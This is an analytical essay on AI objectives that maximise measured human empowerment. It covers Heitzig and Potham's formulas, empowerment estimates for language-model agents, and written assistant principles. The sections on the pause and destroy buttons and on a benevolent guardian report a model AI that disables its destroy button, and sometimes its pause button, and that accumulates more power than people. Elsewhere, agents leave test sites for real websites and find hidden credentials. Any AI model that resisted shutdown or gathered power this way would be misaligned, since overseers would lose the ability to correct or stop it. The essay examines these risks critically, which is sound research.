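Ding and colleagues likewise want to judge AI systems on more than task completion, including their effects on a person's capability, autonomy, wellbeing and relationships. They don't treat engagement or dependence as signs of success. Tracking these outcomes separately would let a developer see that Travis was getting faster at his job and worse at arithmetic. But the AI would still need a rule for weighing his speed against his arithmetic skills when he next asked it to add two numbers.

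## What an AI would need in order to follow the rule

Suppose a developer has settled every question so far and wants an AI to maximise Heitzig and Potham's long-term score for human power. Even to decide which road to clear first, the AI needs a world model, a list of people and what each of them can do, a model of how each person would act for each possible goal, and a way to calculate the score.

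### A model of the world

The world model has to predict what follows from every combination of actions that the AI and the people might take. An exact calculation starts from the final states and works backwards through all the others, which is possible only in tiny worlds. A world completely described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible states. 300 such facts would barely describe a street, but they allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

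Researchers have built models of larger settings. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* cites work on self-driving cars and on video generators that might serve as simulators, but treats training a suitable model as difficult and outside its scope. Heitzig and Potham's own experiment used a small grid, where a robot unlocked a door for one simulated person.

The most dangerous errors in the AI's model are those that overstate what people can do. If the model lists Lena's road as clear when snow has blocked it, the AI has no reason to send the plough, and her score stays high while she is stuck at home. The opposite mistake only wastes a trip by the plough.

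Some predictions also make themselves true. If an AI cancels the bus to the beach because it predicts that nobody will take it, nobody will. Heitzig and Potham expect this problem in any model that an AI uses to make decisions, and suggest that asking the model counterfactual questions might help.

### People and their possible actions

In a simulation, the programmer supplies the people and their possible moves. In the real world, the AI would have to find people through cameras, records or conversations, and would miss some. It could block a missed person's road forever without penalty, because the score counts only the people it has found.

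Actions are harder to list than people. Lena can say any sentence she likes, and a few sentences, such as "I resign", would change her life. If the AI leaves her ability to appeal against a fine off the list, closing the appeals office won't affect her score.

She also acts on what she has seen and remembers, which may differ from what the AI has seen. Heitzig and Potham wrote a version of their 2025 equations for this case, in which the AI must also keep track of everyone's memories.

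### How people would act for each goal

Language models have learned a lot about habits and social norms from human writing, and Heitzig and Potham hope to use this knowledge. In their otherwise simple model of behaviour, a person follows habit some of the time and chooses by the Boltzmann rule the rest of the time, where β measures how reliably she picks the best option. They suggest estimating β from observations and cite research that infers mental workload from recordings of the brain's electrical activity, though few people would feel freer if an AI had to make such recordings before it could help them.

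A wrong estimate can determine whether the AI lets someone choose. In one of the 2025 examples, a person wants a robot to do either A or B. The robot can promise that one button will make it do A and the other B, or it can do A without asking. If she presses the right button with probability p, her capability for each goal is p. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, the promise gives her log2(2p²) bits. Doing A without asking gives her 0 bits, because she is certain to get A and can't get B. The promise scores higher only if p is above about 71%.

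Suppose Lena would press the right button 95% of the time, which makes the promise worth 0.85 bits. If the AI instead estimates 70%, it values the promise at −0.03 bits and decides for her.

An AI may behave better with a less accurate model of how people behave. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham had the robot assume that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. They chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make promises, and acknowledged that it wasn't meant to be realistic. Replacing it with a more accurate model of people who trust the robot could weaken that reason.

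Even a fixed model of a person's behaviour may not give a single estimate of her power. If she expects to make many mistakes later, a good first step hardly seems worthwhile, so she takes it less reliably and her low expectations come true. Higher expectations can be self-fulfilling in the same way. Heitzig and Potham give an example with only two states where up to three such patterns of expectation and behaviour satisfy the equations. The AI's estimate would then depend on which pattern its calculation found.

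### Estimating the score

For worlds too large to calculate exactly, Heitzig and Potham propose training the model of human behaviour first and the robot's policy second. They aren't sure the second stage will settle on a stable policy, because each change in the robot's behaviour changes what people can achieve, and so changes the reward the robot is learning from.

Estimates of effective empowerment have reached more realistic settings. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) wanted to measure how capable AI agents are without writing a test for every skill. These agents are controlled by language models and act step by step, for example by browsing websites. The method, EELMA, turns text into lists of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. Like Myers and colleagues' assistant, it then measures influence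 by how much knowing the agent's latest action improves predictions of what comes later.

Song and colleagues could compare these estimates with exact values in two small worlds, a five-by-five grid and the Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods). The correlation was between 0.80 and 0.94. When the same situation could be described in different words, counting observations gave errors of 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 in the puzzle, while EELMA's errors were 0.05 and 0.13.

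They then tested four language models from 2024 and 2025 on imitation websites. On three of the four kinds of site, agents with higher estimated empowerment also did better at their tasks, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Across all the sites together, the correlation was only 0.39. On the imitation of the discussion site Reddit, one model failed most of its tasks but still got quite a high empowerment estimate, because in 40% of its runs it had left the imitation site for real websites. In a simulated shop's customer service, smaller models tried to use tools that didn't exist, and the variety of the resulting error messages raised their estimates.

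An AI that maximised such an estimate for people could exploit the same flaw. For example, it could give Lena an application form that rejects each answer with a different explanation. Her answers would affect what she saw next, so her estimated empowerment would be high, but she would never get the permit.

The data would also be hard to collect. Song and colleagues used 800 runs in total for their basic tests of the two small worlds, but nobody can run Lena's life hundreds of times. An AI would have to combine data from many people and assume that they resemble her. It would also estimate the effect of what she usually does, so the problem of the woman who always visits her mother would remain.

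### Pushing an imperfect score too hard

A modest error in the score becomes more serious when an AI searches for the plan with the highest score. Suppose every plan would really give Lena 3 bits, but the AI's estimates are typically off by half a bit in either direction. If the AI considers ten plans, the highest estimate will be about 3.8 bits. If it considers 1,000, the highest will be about 4.6, but that plan would still give her only 3.

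This example assumes random errors, but an omission can do more damage. If the list of goals leaves out privacy, the AI will give up any amount of it for a small gain in something on the list. Heitzig and Potham think that their score will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and that fully maximising the score might drive those aspects to very bad levels.

They therefore propose soft maximisation, which makes better actions more probable without always choosing the best. The probability of each action is proportional to

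2^(β × Q),

where Q is the long-term score the AI expects after the action. Here β describes the AI instead of a person. At β = 1, the AI is twice as likely to choose an action that scores one bit higher than another. At β = 5, the final setting in the 2025 experiment, it is 32 times as likely. If the difference is only a tenth of a bit, the ratio at β = 5 is about 1.4, so the AI doesn't commit itself on the basis of a difference that may be an error.

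This protection is weaker against large errors. If a flaw in the estimate makes a terrible plan look 20 bits better than the alternative, the AI will choose it all but about one time in a million, even at β = 1.

Soft maximisation can also choose a bad action when the score is right. At β = 1, an action that is 20 bits worse has about a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen. An AI that faced such a choice ten million times would almost certainly take the bad action at least once.

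The number of actions on the AI's list matters too. If there is one good action and 1,000 bad ones that each score five bits less, the AI picks the good one only 3% of the time at β = 1. Dividing the bad actions into more specific ones lowers that chance further. A higher β reduces these problems but brings back the danger of full maximisation.

### Promises that bind the AI

An AI can't secure everyone's freedom without power of its own. To stop Omar from locking Lena in her house, it has to be stronger than Omar. Heitzig and Potham argue that their objective would lead the AI to limit itself by making binding commitments.

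Suppose the robot with two buttons makes no promise but secretly plans how to respond to each one. The person can only guess which button does what, so she has a 50% chance of getting the outcome she wants, whether that is A or B. With ζ = 2, she has −1 bit. A promise that she understands perfectly gives her 1 bit.

Their theorem extends this to whole policies. Suppose the robot promises to follow the policy it would have followed without a promise. Its behaviour stays the same, but the person now knows what to expect, so she can pursue every goal at least as well as before. Since the score rises when her capabilities rise, the promise can't lower it.

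The proof assumes a single, perfectly rational person and a robot that fully maximises its objective. The person must also understand the entire policy, and Heitzig and Potham accept that this will usually be impossible. For cases where only a few labelled buttons are available, they suggest grouping her possible goals and giving each group the policy that serves it best.

The harder assumption to meet is that the AI can't break its promise. A locked mechanism could bind a simple robot, but an AI that can rewrite its own software or build another machine may be able to escape. If the promise really is unbreakable, an AI whose world model was wrong when it made the promise has to keep repeating the mistake.

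### The pause button and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham also ask whether the AI would let a person pause or destroy it. In their example, the person can reach y goals with the AI's help and x without it. A working pause button adds one more goal she can reach, and a working destroy button adds another. The AI expects her to keep it paused for a share p of the time, and to destroy it with probability q at each step if she can.

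With the settings for inequality between people and over time at 1, the penalty at each step is 1 divided by the number of goals she can reach. The AI leaves the pause button working if this lowers the average penalty:

(1 − γp)/(y + 1) + γp/(x + 1) < 1/y.

Suppose she can reach 100 goals with the AI and 90 without it, and γ is 0.99. The AI then permits the pause button as long as it expects her to keep it paused less than about 9% of the time.

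Destroying the AI would end its help permanently, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, all future steps together count for as much as 100 present ones. If the human pauses the AI 1% of the time, the AI leaves the destroy button working only if it expects her to press that button less than about once in 1,200 steps. Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most settings the AI will permit a pause button and disable a destroy button.

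This is less reassuring for a very useful AI. If its help raises the number of goals she can reach from 10 to 1,000, the AI disables even the pause button unless she uses the button less than about 0.001% of the time. The definitions in the 2026 version imply that each button doubles her number of goals, which would raise the limit to about 1%, although that version's numerical example fits the simple count used here. On either calculation, people would find it hardest to pause the AI they relied on most.

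The example also leaves out the best reason for having a destroy button. A person would probably press it because she believed the AI was harming her, but in this example the AI always helps, so that belief would always be false. Heitzig and Potham separately propose making the AI assume a small chance that it will turn against people, which would give it some reason to keep the button working, but they don't repeat the calculation with that assumption.

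### An AI with more power than the people it helps

Another of the 2025 examples shows how the AI could become more powerful than people without trying to. A robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, and each switch controls one feature of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half the switches, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot hands over the switches people can use, keeps the others because handing them over takes time and wouldn't help anyone, and then opens the next box.

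Suppose each box has two switches for people and three for the robot. After 100 boxes, people control 200 features of the world and the robot controls 300. Each box increases human power, so the objective gives the robot no reason to stop. If the robot must use its own switches to open the next box, it will. Otherwise, it has no reason to use them.

Soft maximisation makes this accumulation more dangerous. If some switches would destroy the world, the robot has a small chance of flipping one even though it knows what they do. A robot that takes this into account will stop opening boxes once such switches become common enough. With a lower β, it stops sooner but is also more likely to open another box by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot plan as if it were prone to mistakes, then act more carefully than the plan assumed.

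They admit that the robot may gain more power than the people it helps, and that it may refuse to let people destroy or even pause it. They argue that these actions aren't clearly undesirable, because the robot takes them only when doing so raises measured human power.

### Living under a benevolent guardian

This defence doesn't answer the republican objection that a slave is unfree even if the master never interferes. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit uses the term "domination" for the master's power to interfere at will.

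Heitzig and Potham's score can't measure domination directly, because it measures what people can achieve under the policy the AI actually follows. Suppose an AI controls every road and lets Lena reach eight places, although it could confine her to her house at any time. If it permanently gave up control of the roads, she could reach only four places, but nobody could take them away. Keeping control scores 3 bits and giving it up scores 2, so the AI keeps control. If the score instead measured what she could reach under the worst policy available to the AI, keeping control would score 0 bits and giving it up would still score 2.

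An AI that assumed it might turn against people would take some account of this. With the settings for inequality, bad years and uncertainty all at 1, its penalty is 1/8 if it keeps control and behaves well, 1 if it keeps control and confines her, and 1/4 if it gives up control. It would therefore give up control if it put the chance of turning against her above 1 in 7. A developer who was confident in the AI would set that chance much lower, so the AI would keep control. Pettit would still object, because he objects to the power to interfere at will, however unlikely the AI is to use it.

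Binding commitments help more, because an AI that can't break a promise can't interfere in ways it has promised not to. But in Heitzig and Potham's theorem, the robot chooses the terms and promises only what it would have done anyway.

Defenders of the guardian can point out that people also dominate each other. Without the AI, Lena might depend on the goodwill of Omar or an employer instead. Pettit accepts that a powerful state can protect people from this kind of domination, provided that citizens control it through laws, elections and the right to challenge its decisions. An AI that disables its own destroy button fails this condition, however many options it provides, while one that people can inspect, stop and change comes much closer to meeting it.

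A developer who accepts this would keep the destroy button out of the AI's reach as a fixed limit, and put up with the risk that people will destroy a useful AI by mistake. The developer would still have to decide who may press it. If anyone can press it, Omar can end the help that Lena relies on, and if only the company that built the AI can, the company becomes the guardian.

### Principles written in words

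Anthropic and OpenAI give their assistants written principles. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) is the final authority on the company's vision for its assistant, Claude. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a move from a simple list of rules to teaching the model how to think. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes the constitution's instruction to "treat users like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". The constitution also distinguishes between the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh, including Anthropic, businesses that build products with Claude, and users. A bystander gives Claude no instructions, so his protection depends on how the constitution leads Claude to think about harm.

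OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised people the freedom to explore, debate and create with AI "without arbitrary restrictions", and kept guardrails against "real harm". Like the slogan, this combines a freedom with a limit. A formula would have to replace the words "arbitrary" and "real" with baselines, weights and a list of rights.

Leaving that work to judgement has clear advantages. A language model can recognise that it is unfair to a manager's colleagues when the assistant books every meeting room for the manager. It can do this without estimating anyone's empowerment, because people have written a great deal about fairness at work. It can also make judgements that were difficult to capture in the formulas, such as that a blue bus adds little choice when there is already a red one, or that a visit to a dying mother matters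 more than a ringtone.

The disadvantage is that nobody can calculate in advance how many rooms the assistant will book. It might book three for one manager and ten for another who worded the request differently, and no theorem would rule out either. Judgement also varies between companies' models, as Sturgeon and colleagues found when they tested how assistants treat users with unusual values. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes. A formula has a similar problem unless the AI calculates the score explicitly, since training a model to maximise a score doesn't guarantee that it will.

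Written principles are easier to challenge than a setting such as ξ = 33, but only if the public can follow them. Anthropic wrote the constitution primarily for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany finds the reason for this choice unclear and asks for more transparency about it. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith wrote much of the text, and many other people and several Claude models contributed. People can object to the published text but have no vote on it. OpenAI defends its own framework in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) by arguing that control of AI shouldn't be concentrated in a few hands, yet the company writes the framework.

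People also disagree about how much judgement an AI should have. In *Claude’s new constitution*, a forum discussion, one commenter reports that several acquaintances prefer what they see as OpenAI's strategy of making models obey orders. They worry that a model with long-term goals could conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good. This worry applies at least as strongly to an AI that maximises human power, since Heitzig and Potham's robot disables its destroy button for this kind of reason. But an AI that only obeys orders does nothing to protect the manager's colleagues, who don't give the orders.

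The two approaches can be combined. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant could follow its user's wishes as long as it doesn't reduce people's overall power in the long run. Estimates of the assistant's own power could also help people supervise it. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, an agent had to find a hidden username and password to do its work and succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Its estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones, although the estimator was given no information that logging in was important. A monitor could use such jumps to spot an agent gaining access to something new. It would still need a list of what the agent may access, because the estimate would rise whether or not the agent had permission.
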